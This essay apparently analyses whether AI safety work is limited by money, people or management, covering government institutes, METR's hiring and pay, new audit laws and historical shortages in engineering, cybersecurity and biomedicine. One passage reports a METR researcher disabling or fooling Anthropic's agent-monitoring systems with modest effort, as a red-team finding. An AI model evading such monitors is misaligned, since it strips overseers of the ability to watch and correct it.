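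Agencies also have little practice at this kind of hiring. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* reports that the US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and that fewer than 3% explicitly asked for AI skills. The share rose to about 8% by 2024, but staff cuts early in Trump's second term may have interrupted the increase. Most of these jobs have nothing to do with AI safety, but the low share asking for AI skills helps explain why, as LawAI found, hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists. Agencies also struggle to fill jobs outside AI. Only 51% of jobs posted on the main federal jobs site lead to a hire, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*.

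NIST has advertised another CAISI post under "direct-hire authority", a faster procedure for occupations in which NIST says it has "a severe shortage of candidates". This is weak evidence that AI safety evaluators in particular are scarce, because an agency needs this kind of justification to use the procedure, and the justification applies to whole occupations.

### Staffing at the regulators

By October 2026, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST requires it to develop guidelines, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluate American and foreign models, and work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Nearly all of this requires people who can run a technical test and then deal with another part of government about the results.

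Its budget is very small for such a list. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. At the midpoint of the advertised pay range, $10 million would cover 63 salaries with nothing left for computing, offices or benefits, so the budget can support fewer staff than that. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

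CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought they might bring it more prominence and money.

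Anyone considering a job there would want to know who is in charge. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a "startup within government" that reports directly to NIST's director, which doesn't fit well with the reports about the White House. NIST's news page lists guidance issued under the centre's new name, including a draft open for comment until February 2027, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research looks too strong. The pause may have applied mainly to reports on particular models.

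The European AI Office has more legal power, because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The 50 FTEs on McAleese's list were a guess at how many people there worked on safety, and the Office's total staff could be much larger. The Office has also relied on outside experts. A GovAI researcher was a vice-chair in drafting its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and LawAI's director advised it on the code's legal aspects. The director also told the European Parliament that the Office needed to build up its capacity. Outside help works well for the temporary job of writing a code, but a regulator can hardly rely on volunteers from think tanks for enforcement, which is permanent work.

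### Jobs created by new laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage serious risks, and protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act has similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

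The audits will probably create few jobs. If the Illinois law covers ten developers and each audit takes eight people three months, the work would take 20 FTEs a year. Even three times that would be small compared with the whole AI safety workforce, though large compared with the 31 FTEs McAleese counted at METR. Companies will probably need more people than the auditors do, because they have to write the frameworks, keep records all year and answer the auditors' questions. State officials will also have to read what the companies send them.

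It is less clear who could do the audits. Part of the job is checking whether a company followed its framework, for example by running the required tests before releasing a model and getting sign-off from the right person. Accountants and compliance specialists know how to collect this kind of evidence. Another part is judging whether the tests were any good, and an accountant would probably miss a bug in the test environment that made a dangerous model look weak. Evaluators like those at METR could catch it, but most of them have never defended an audit opinion in court.

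Auditors must also be independent, which shrinks the pool further. GovAI's researchers have worked out how third parties could check whether companies follow their frameworks, and in 2026 GovAI planned more research on audits and on compliance with the new laws. But it also advises companies on the design of those frameworks, so it would be an awkward choice of auditor. A mixed team would probably be most practical, with an audit or law firm running the process and technical evaluators running the tests. Some of those evaluators would have to come from organisations already busy with work created by the new laws, or from the companies themselves after a cooling-off period.

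### Teaching policy to technologists, or technology to policy staff

People in the field disagree about whether AI or government is easier to learn second. Some think governments should bring in technologists and teach them how government works. LawAI argues that because AI changes so fast, the people with the most current knowledge usually work at the frontier, and most of them are outside government. MATS's interviewees thought fellows could learn the political side by working in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and that this was far more valuable than doing a policy project in isolation.

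But the MATS finding can also support the opposite view. If political knowledge comes only from years of experience, it may be quicker to teach AI to people who already have it. Some of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought a few weeks were enough for most generalist roles. GovAI has a part-time, twelve-week course on AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025, and it planned a round for congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026. IAPS has had fellows from both fields, including a former AI engineer at Intel and a former senior Army official with more than twenty years in national security and technology policy, who used the fellowship to work on putting state AI safety laws into practice.

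Secondments, in which an organisation lends someone to a government body, are the most direct way to teach policy to technologists. GovAI has lent staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, an international economic organisation, and says it increased the number of secondments over the past year. It doesn't report what the secondees achieved or how many stayed in government. Most of the other evidence is about whether participants were satisfied, not whether they went on to write better rules. In GovAI's survey, 90% of respondents would strongly recommend the course. A fellow on a similar scheme at Imperial College London told the Imperial Policy Forum that it had deepened their appreciation of the need to connect technical innovation with policymaking.

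In the United States, the law also limits who can lend staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from outside the federal government and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the people with the relevant skills. LawAI suggests that Congress could let companies take part, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would matter a great deal, because an engineer on loan from a frontier lab might draft rules that the lab would have to follow.

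LawAI also proposed a reserve of experts who would get their security clearances in advance and train together. In 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A reserve could remove the delays in an emergency, but it would do little for routine work such as reading incident reports, which needs people who are there every week.

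The better choice probably depends on the task. An official who negotiates the definition of an incident needs enough technical knowledge to ask good questions, which a part-time course and regular contact with engineers may provide. Someone who judges whether a company's test results are believable needs years of technical experience, which no course for policy staff can replace. A state agency with five posts might therefore fill three or four with experienced officials who take such a course, and use the rest to hire evaluators at the highest salary it can offer.

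## How safety teams hire as they grow

An agency that wants to hire an evaluator has to compete with METR, which offers up to $503,000 and still can't find as many people as it wants. METR's growth seems to have slowed. Its job advert *Head of Operations*, online by September 2024, gives a staff of about 20. McAleese put METR at 31 FTEs a year later, and it had 35 staff in August 2026. It therefore grew by about 55% in the first year and 13% in the next 11 months. McAleese's figure is a guess, so the true slowdown may be smaller.

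### METR's applicants and its vacancies

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that AI safety research was limited mainly by a shortage of people, not money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that she wanted a team many times larger and could already raise the money for it.

The claim about money is easy to believe. According to AI Engineer's short profile *METR*, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The jobs site Simplify compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. If each employee costs METR $500,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $71 million would pay for its 35 staff for four years. METR also uses the companies' AI models for free, which saves it a good deal of money.

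METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, gives a more positive account of hiring. It attributes several kinds of hire to "strong interest from candidates" and support from donors. METR recruited researchers from top doctoral programmes, hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time, and added operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer.

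Both accounts can be true if METR attracts plenty of applicants but too few experienced researchers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join if there were a clear system of regulation, since METR's pay is close to theirs but comes without shares. This suggests that many of the people METR lacks work at AI companies. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, an undated METR advert, offers $250,000 to $450,000 but adds that METR might pay far more for very experienced and exceptional researchers, which suggests that it doesn't have enough of them.

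METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, who want to know that METR is using their money to hire staff, while Barnes was speaking to a publication that potential recruits read.

METR may also have had to replace people who left. The progress report mentions hiring researchers, contractors, and operations and policy staff, all in the plural, which implies at least six hires in four months. Yet the headcount rose by only four in 11 months. If both headcounts are right, at least two people left, unless McAleese had already counted the contractors.

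Demand for METR's staff grew in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access to the company similar to an employee's. The team has six people (Irwin, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026), about a sixth of METR's August headcount. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). At its August headcount, METR would have five people left for all its other work if it placed six in each of five companies.

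New laws could increase demand further. Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an independent risk evaluation of models roughly every four months and an annual audit. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves.

### Safety teams inside the labs

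A lab's safety team can grow only as fast as the company approves positions for it, and when someone leaves, the company may not replace them.

Companies sometimes close a safety team. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. Reorganisations like this make safety headcounts hard to track, because some members may continue the same research elsewhere in the company.

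A fellowship lets a lab try someone out before offering them a permanent post. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot programme that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and gives fellows a mentor, a monthly stipend and computing support. Each fellow should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. METR's hiring process often includes a paid in-person trial of about two days, roughly a fiftieth of the time OpenAI would have to assess a full-time fellow.

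The extra time matters because three months is often too short to judge whether someone can work independently. But OpenAI does not give fellows access to its internal systems, so its programme, like Anthropic's, is a much better test for research posts than for production jobs.

Fellows bear most of the risk in this arrangement. Applications for OpenAI's programme closed on 3 May, nine months before it ends, and the announcement does not mention jobs afterwards.

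The share of fellows whom a lab later hires can also mislead. Suppose a lab takes 30 fellows and hires 12 of them. If it would have found ten of the 12 through ordinary interviews, the fellowship brought in only two extra people. But some of the 18 it didn't hire may go to non-profits, which then benefit from a trial that the lab paid for. METR got much the same information as such a trial gives, because it had seen its contractors' work before it offered them permanent jobs.

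### What each employer can offer

On salary alone, METR can compete with the labs. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offers $285,548 to $503,116, and Anthropic's Claude 4-era advert for alignment researchers offered $315,000 to $340,000. The difference in total pay comes from equity, meaning shares in the company or the right to buy them.

For example, a lab might offer a researcher a salary of $330,000 and shares worth $1.2 million, a quarter of which become the researcher's each year for four years. METR might offer $400,000. At the current share price, the lab's offer is worth $630,000 a year, or $230,000 more than METR's. If the shares double in value, the gap grows to $530,000. If they become worthless, METR's offer is $70,000 a year higher.

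Leaving a lab can cost even more than turning down an offer from one. After two years, the researcher in this example would give up unvested shares worth $600,000 at the original price. They would keep their vested shares, but Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Someone who left Anthropic for METR would have to sell their Anthropic shares to meet this standard, and would miss any later rise in the price.

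METR can offer independence and the chance to compare several companies. It also matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which is generous for a non-profit but small compared with the shares a lab offers.

Governments can pay much less. The £145,000 at the top of UK AISI's usual technical range is less than half of METR's maximum at any recent exchange rate. Government managers usually have to follow fixed pay bands even when they have money to spare, so UK AISI has to rely on its access, its influence and applicants' sense of public service to attract staff.

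When the labs raise their pay, a smaller employer that matches it for new recruits will probably have to raise pay for its existing staff too. For example, a non-profit with 35 staff who each earn $400,000 has a payroll of $14 million. If the next recruit will only come for $480,000, the existing staff have good reason to ask for the same. Giving them all an extra $80,000 costs $2.8 million a year, so hiring one more person costs $3.28 million a year in total. If the non-profit has to keep its payroll at $14 million, it can employ only 29 people at the new rate.

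A well-funded organisation such as METR can afford such a pay increase. One with five staff and a two-year grant may have to hire and train less experienced people, who may then leave for a lab. A government institute with fixed pay bands is in a similar position.

It isn't clear how much METR has raised its pay. A METR advert that was online by May 2024 offered $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist, which makes the 2026 range look like a large rise. But another METR advert, online by the same month, offered $209,000 to $555,000 for a technical post. The jobs differ, and the top of that second range is higher than the top of the 2026 range.

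Higher pay increases the workforce only if it attracts people who would otherwise do something else, or keeps people who would have left. If two safety employers bid for the same researcher, the field pays more for the same work.

### From the labs to METR

Two researchers left lab safety teams for METR in the late summer of 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic and explained why two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Engels thought the risks from advanced AI had become too high.

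International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) covered both moves on 11 September, the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence. Benton and Engels had left two to three weeks before they wrote about leaving, so Coxon's resignation did not cause their moves. It did lead Benton, who had planned to write later, to say more immediately.

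These moves don't by themselves make the AI safety workforce larger, because METR gained two people and the labs' safety teams lost two. Whether the workforce grows depends on who fills the posts those two people left, as the table shows for one researcher who moves from a lab to METR.

| Who fills the vacant post at the lab | Lab's safety team | METR | AI safety workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −1 | +1 | No change |
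| Someone from another safety organisation, which does not replace them | No change | +1 | No change |
| An engineer from outside AI safety | No change | +1 | +1 |

Google DeepMind's team was already advertising in July 2026, before Engels left, so it may well have found a replacement, whether from inside or outside the field.

Coxon's case is harder to classify because news reports disagree about Coxon's work. IT之家 reports that Coxon worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Research on pretraining mostly makes models more capable. But ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes Coxon as a former safety researcher. IT之家's description is more specific, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, the resignation did not shrink the AI safety workforce, which would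 gain one person if Coxon took a safety job.

METR also recruits from other parts of the field. Its staff page lists Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who came from the non-profit Redwood Research. Grantmakers are scarce too, so hiring one can make that shortage worse. METR's recruits from doctoral programmes are more likely to add to the AI safety workforce, at least if they would otherwise have worked outside the field.

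A move can still be worthwhile when the total stays the same. Benton argues that the public can't support limits on AI development while only the companies can see what is happening inside them, and wants to show that independent checks are possible. An earlier case suggests how much one evaluator with good access can find. METR told its supporters that one of its researchers, who spent some weeks inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's existing systems for monitoring AI agents with modest effort. The researcher would have been caught almost immediately if those systems had also covered their notes. Someone who has worked at a lab should know even better where to look.

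But recruiting from labs makes it harder for METR to appear independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, too little authority and too many ties to Anthropic to hold the company to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standards for financial auditors. If METR adopted such standards, it would lose some of the candidates who know most about how labs work.

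Lab employees may also have become warier of talking to outside evaluators. According to Simplify, OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom said they were fired for their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

Nobody seems to have published application numbers from after September 2026, so it is unclear whether the publicity brought new people into the field. Even a large increase in applications would be hard to interpret without knowing how many applicants already worked on AI safety and how many met the employers' requirements.

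### The costs of growing fast

No safety employer seems to have published figures on how rapid growth strained it. As a rough illustration, if METR doubled from 35 to 70 people in a year while 10% of its original staff left, it would have to hire about 39 people, who would make up about 55% of its staff at the end of the year.

Each newcomer might take up a fifth of one colleague's time for the first six months. For 39 newcomers, that comes to about four person-years, or 11% of what the original 35 people could do in a year. This seems manageable if everyone helps. If only eight people know the work well enough to teach it, they would spend half of their time that year training newcomers. The same limit on supervision slows the growth in senior researchers.

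Choosing new hires also takes time. If METR gave in-person trials to three candidates for each hire, and each trial took two days of staff time, 39 hires would require 234 staff days, or about one person's working year.

Lowering the standard for new staff may do less harm than employers fear. Suppose again that the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance is 0.5. If an employer hires the top-scoring 2% of applicants, the average hire will perform better than about 89% of the pool. If it hires the top 10%, it gets five times as many people, and the average hire will still perform better than about 81% of the pool.

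But an average doesn't show how much damage one person can do. If a METR evaluator misses a bug that makes a dangerous model look weak, a company or regulator may rely on the result. In exploratory research, a weak recruit's failed project mostly wastes that person's time and some of a supervisor's. METR therefore has more reason to hire cautiously than a team looking for new ideas.

Fast growth can also change an organisation's culture. When more than half of the staff are new, they learn many of its habits from one another. Evaluators need to read transcripts patiently and give companies unwelcome news, and both habits could weaken if nobody has time to teach them. If most new staff came from the same lab, they might also share its assumptions about which risks are acceptable.

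Some of the people METR trains will eventually leave, and its work inside the labs may make this more likely. Anthropic can now watch six METR staff at work for months and learn more about them than it would from an interview, and it can also offer them shares.

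## Labour shortages in cybersecurity, engineering and biomedical research

Employers in other fields have complained about staff shortages for decades, and some of those complaints can now be compared with what happened later. A few of the shortages were real and eased once pay rose. In other cases, employers mainly lacked the money to hire people, or a burst of new funding drew in trainees who later could not find permanent posts.

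### ISC2's workforce gap

ISC2, a membership body that certifies cybersecurity professionals, used to publish a yearly estimate of the global shortage of cybersecurity workers. It asked people in the profession how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, then subtracted the number already working in the field. ITPro's *Global cyber security skills gap widens to three million* reports an early estimate of almost three million, based on a survey of almost 1,500 people. By 2024 the gap was 4.8 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*, and closing it would have required the workforce of 5.5 million to grow by 87%.

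Computer Weekly reported that the gap between the number of cybersecurity workers needed and the number employed had grown by 19% in a year. ISC2 estimated that 9.5 million workers were needed in 2023, and the 2024 figures imply 10.3 million. But the workforce grew by only 0.1%, or about 5,500 people, according to Security Management's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*. Almost all of the increase in the gap therefore came from higher estimates of how many workers organisations needed. Over the same period, the share of ISC2's respondents who reported budget cuts rose from 30% to 37%.

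Suppose a hospital has ten security staff, its head of security thinks it needs 18, and its finance department has approved one new post. ISC2's method would record a gap of eight, but only one person could get a job there. Even if the head of security is right that the hospital is unsafe with 11 staff, training seven more people would not help, because the hospital would not employ them.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron made this criticism of shortage claims in 1959, long before ISC2's surveys. They argued that people who said the United States had too few engineers usually meant that the country ought to want more of them, so their concern was "really a shortage of demand" (quoted in Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, *Occupational Labor Shortages*, 2013). Economists normally use the word "shortage" only when employers persistently want to hire more people at the going rate of pay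 than are willing to take the jobs.

In 2025, ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the workforce gap, explaining that respondents now considered missing skills more important than missing people (*Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, 2025). Of the 16,029 respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. Lack of money was about as common a cause as lack of supply. While 30% said their organisations could not find people with the right skills, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and another 10% could find suitable people but not afford them. In ISC2's July 2026 research on how AI is changing security jobs, about two-thirds of participants spent more time deciding when to trust AI output.

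*The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS, 2026) reports that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and argues that this is a bigger problem than having too few staff. SANS sells security training, and a skills shortage benefits organisations that sell training or certificates at least as much as a shortage of people does, so this claim also deserves some suspicion.

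A gap of 4.8 million workers is hard to reconcile with the job market for beginners. American adverts for security jobs fell in 2026, and junior roles grew far more slowly than senior ones. Only 3% of ISC2's respondents had entered the field through an internship or apprenticeship, whereas 56% had come from jobs in information technology. Because of the job market, 28% had considered changing careers, and 16% regretted entering the field. These figures don't measure how long beginners search for a first job, but they would be surprising if employers were really trying to hire 4.8 million people.

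### Engineers and the dynamic shortage

American worries about a shortage of engineers grew sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists were puzzled, because in a free market pay should rise until a shortage disappears. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense such a shortage could exist, and Arrow and Capron (1959) gave an answer in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*.

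Employers are slow to raise pay when they have trouble hiring, because they need time to notice that other firms are paying more, and long-term contracts can delay them further. After a single rise in demand, pay catches up and the shortage ends. But if demand keeps rising, so does the pay needed to balance the market, and actual pay stays behind it. Posts then remain empty year after year even though pay keeps rising. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage.

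Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, set out the mathematics for many linked occupations. For a single occupation, let X be the number of unfilled posts. Demand grows by e posts a year at unchanged pay. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts a more workers and leads employers to drop b posts. For every unfilled post, pay rises by k thousand dollars a year. The shortage then changes at the rate

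dX/dt = e − k(a + b)X.

The shortage grows until it reaches e/(k(a + b)) and stays there for as long as demand keeps growing. Pay meanwhile rises by e/(a + b) thousand dollars a year.

In this invented example, e = 200, a = 15, b = 5 and k = 0.025, so employers raise pay by $25 for each unfilled post. The table shows the market year by year, with demand rising at the start of each year and pay adjusting afterwards.

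| Year | Unfilled posts before pay adjusts | Pay rise | Posts the rise fills or removes | Unfilled posts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | $7,500 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 350 | $8,750 | 175 | 175 |
| Long run | 400 | $10,000 | 200 | 200 |

If demand stopped growing after the third year, the 175 unfilled posts would halve each year without any special programme. The speed at which employers react affects the size of the shortage but not the long-run rise in pay. If they reacted twice as fast, pay would still rise by $10,000 a year in the long run, but there would be only 200 unfilled posts before each adjustment and none after it. Arrow also found that pay would rise in related occupations where demand had not grown, because employers would start to recruit from them.

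Arrow thought this explained some aspects of the shortage of engineers after the war, but Kuehn and Salzman report that economists in the 1950s and 1960s found little evidence of a classic shortage in data on pay, employment and graduates. The model is more useful for assessing claims of a shortage, because it implies that pay should be rising quickly if there is one.

It also leaves out training time. In the example, 15 more workers appear as soon as pay rises by $1,000, but an engineering degree takes about four years.

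### Alarms followed by gluts

When training takes years, students choose a field based on its current pay but enter the job market later. Richard Freeman described the result in 1971 as a cobweb. High pay attracts many students, who graduate together and push pay down. Fewer students then enroll, which leads to another shortage.

Petroleum engineering came close to this pattern. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) summarises a study of the jump in demand early this century, which followed decades of little hiring. Companies raised starting pay, and graduate numbers began to climb within two or three years. By 2015 there were five times as many graduates as in 2005–06, more than the industry was hiring, and the oil price had fallen. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, had foreseen the problem and tried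 to limit their intake, but other universities expanded.

Students may be less short-sighted than the cobweb model assumes. The economists Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen found that would-be engineers look ahead, and that fewer people start an engineering degree when many are already studying for one, which should make the swings smaller. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* discusses this work and adds that doctorates are harder to time, because training takes longer and turning points show up in the data only years later.

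The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued in a 2014 book that American science has repeatedly gone through the same cycle since the Second World War. Somebody raises an alarm about a shortage, the government responds with money and training places, and a few years later there are too many graduates for the jobs. In September 1958, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* described an outpouring of concern about a lack of scientists and engineers, even though the country was in a recession, some engineers had lost their jobs and demand for new graduates had fallen.

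In the 1980s, company leaders and officials, including some at the National Science Foundation, warned of another shortage. The predicted "seller's market" never arrived, and unemployment among people with new technical doctorates rose, according to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The foundation's head later apologised for the agency's part in the alarm. Claiming a shortage can help an industry get more visas for foreign workers, as Barnow and colleagues point out.

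A shortage can be real even if a glut follows it. Petroleum companies raised pay because they could not hire enough engineers. The mistake was to assume that demand would stay as high as it was during a few years of fast hiring.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress then held the budget roughly flat. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how this affected researchers.

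The new money mostly created temporary jobs. The number of postdocs rose quickly, especially those born abroad. American universities could not produce new doctorates fast enough, so laboratories recruited people trained abroad. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* notes that postdocs had not foreseen the size or speed of the increase, so few can have planned their careers around it.

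Permanent posts did not keep up, although the evidence depends on which posts one counts. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports no matching increase in permanent faculty posts. Even among holders of an elite NIH fellowship who started in 1992–94, only 27% had a tenured or tenure-track post after eight years. But *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that medical schools had 48% more faculty with PhDs in 2004 than in 1993, though their number then levelled off or fell. More of these NIH fellows ended up in industry than in tenured research posts, so those who left universities did not necessarily leave research.

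While the NIH budget was doubling, about 25% of grant applications succeeded. From 2003 to 2006 the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20%, but applications still rose. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied several times, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* reports that success rates fell to historic lows between 2003 and 2013. Real spending in 2007 was 10.9% below its 2004 level, and the NIH cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9%.

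Scientists won their first R01, the standard grant for running an independent laboratory, at an average age of 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 or younger received 22% of grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Most of this trend began before funding nearly doubled, so the extra money did not cause it, but it did not reverse it either.

One of the two main reasons the money produced junior researchers faster than permanent posts is how laboratories work. A senior scientist wins a grant for a few years and uses it to pay students and postdocs, who do most of the experiments. A university that creates a permanent post has to pay for it long after the grant ends. According to the National Academies chapter, research grants can also create demand for graduate students even when there is no matching demand for people with doctorates.

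The other reason is that hiring depends more on how fast a budget is growing than on how large it is. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 over five years, adding 200 a year, while 5% of its staff leave each year. In the fifth year it hires 290 people, 200 for new posts and 90 to replace those who left. If the budget then stays level, it hires 100 replacements in the sixth year. Hiring has fallen by about two thirds without any budget cut, just as the students who started during the boom are finishing their training.

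The boom may not have produced much extra research. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a finding that the number of American biomedical publications rose no faster after 1999 than before. They recommend slower, steadier growth, and a reserve within each grant that universities could use to support researchers when spending levels off. AI safety funders, whose spending rose very quickly in 2026, could adopt such reserves without slowing the growth of their spending.

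### How the Manhattan Project found its staff

The Manhattan Project is the usual counterexample to the advice to grow slowly. It employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, about two years after the army took charge. Most of them built or operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and far fewer were scientists.

The effort began slowly. Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, which Leo Szilard had largely drafted, was dated 2 August 1939 but did not reach Roosevelt until 11 October, according to *Industrializing a small field*. The effort grew quickly once Vannevar Bush had the president's authority and money. Bush personally recruited the presidents of MIT and Harvard; Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences and chairman of Bell Labs; and Richard Tolman, dean of Caltech's graduate school. These people ran institutions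 full of trained scientists and could redirect many of those scientists at once.

The project therefore mainly recruited scientists who were already experts, whereas the NIH doubling relied on trainees. Recruiting experts avoids most of the years of training, but it requires many suitable people doing less urgent work. Physics had many such people in 1942 because the war had interrupted ordinary research and given scientists a strong reason to leave it.

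Other conditions were just as unusual. The government could pay almost any price and had first claim on scarce labour and materials. The goal was definite enough for managers to divide the work among thousands of people who did not know what it was for. Many of the scientists had university posts to return to, so the project did not have to offer them careers. A field without these conditions can copy Bush's personal approach to senior scientists but is unlikely to grow as fast.

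### Testing a claimed shortage

Economists have no single test for a labour shortage. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee uses 14 measures to decide which occupations have shortages serious enough to justify admitting foreign workers. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) examined four occupations with a reputation for shortages, including pharmacists and special education teachers, and found no current shortage in any of them, although the study took place during a severe recession.

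The most obvious sign of a labour shortage is pay that rises faster than in jobs with similar requirements, preferably for several years, since a single good year may mean little. Petroleum engineering met this test, but cybersecurity did not clearly meet it in 2025, because 20% of ISC2's respondents had received no rise in the past year and 57% had received a rise of between 1 and 9%.

Pay can also be a misleading sign of a shortage. It may stay flat during a real shortage if a government sets it, as with many home care workers. An employer that has to pay all its staff alike, like the non-profit with 35 staff described earlier, may also leave a post empty because hiring one more person would mean raising everyone's pay. Barnow and colleagues would not call that a shortage, since the employer is hiring as many people as it wants at the pay it has chosen.

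The time it takes to fill posts is harder to measure, but Barnow and colleagues think an increase in the number and duration of vacancies is the best indication of a shortage. The change matters more than the level, because even a healthy market has some vacancies. The reason a post stayed open also matters. If an employer puts candidates through eight stages over eight months, a long vacancy may only reflect slow selection.

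Shortage estimates should count only funded vacancies, where an employer has the money and is ready to hire now. This excludes most of the gap ISC2 reports. How long the funding will last also matters, because the NIH doubling paid for many real but temporary posts.

Employers who are truly short of people usually relax their entry requirements. They might accept less experience, train recruits themselves, search in new places or give part of the job to someone else. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said their organisations had put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles because of skills shortages. This is some evidence that the shortage is real, but a tight budget can have the same effect. Employers cannot relax requirements where the law demands a licence, and some professions raise theirs while staff are scarce, as American pharmacists did when they began to require a doctorate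 from new entrants.

Finally, a general shortage should make it easy for beginners to find work. If competent newcomers search for months, employers may still lack people with particular experience, since a new toolmaker can't replace one with twenty years in the trade. In that case, training more beginners helps only if enough of them can stay long enough to gain that experience and there are permanent posts for them afterwards. Biomedical research could easily hire postdocs during the boom, but the share who had a lasting research post eight years later was a better measure of how many the field needed.

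## Is the limit money, people or management?

In the late 1990s, American biomedical research had too few trained people to use all its new funding, but within a decade it had more trained people than jobs. The limit on growth can also change within a single organisation, and much faster.

Suppose a non-profit has $5 million a year and each post costs $250,000, so it can pay 20 people. Plenty of qualified juniors apply, but its four senior researchers can each supervise only three. It therefore employs 16 people and leaves $1 million unspent. Neither more money nor more junior applicants would let it hire anyone else. A fifth senior would fill four posts (the senior's own and three for juniors) and use up the budget. Money would then limit hiring, and a sixth senior could only take a junior's place. To grow further, the non-profit would need both more money and another senior.

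The result also depends on what the fifth senior costs.

| Change | People employed | Money left over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $1 million |
| $1 million more | 16 | $2 million |
| A fifth senior at $250,000 | 20 | Nothing |
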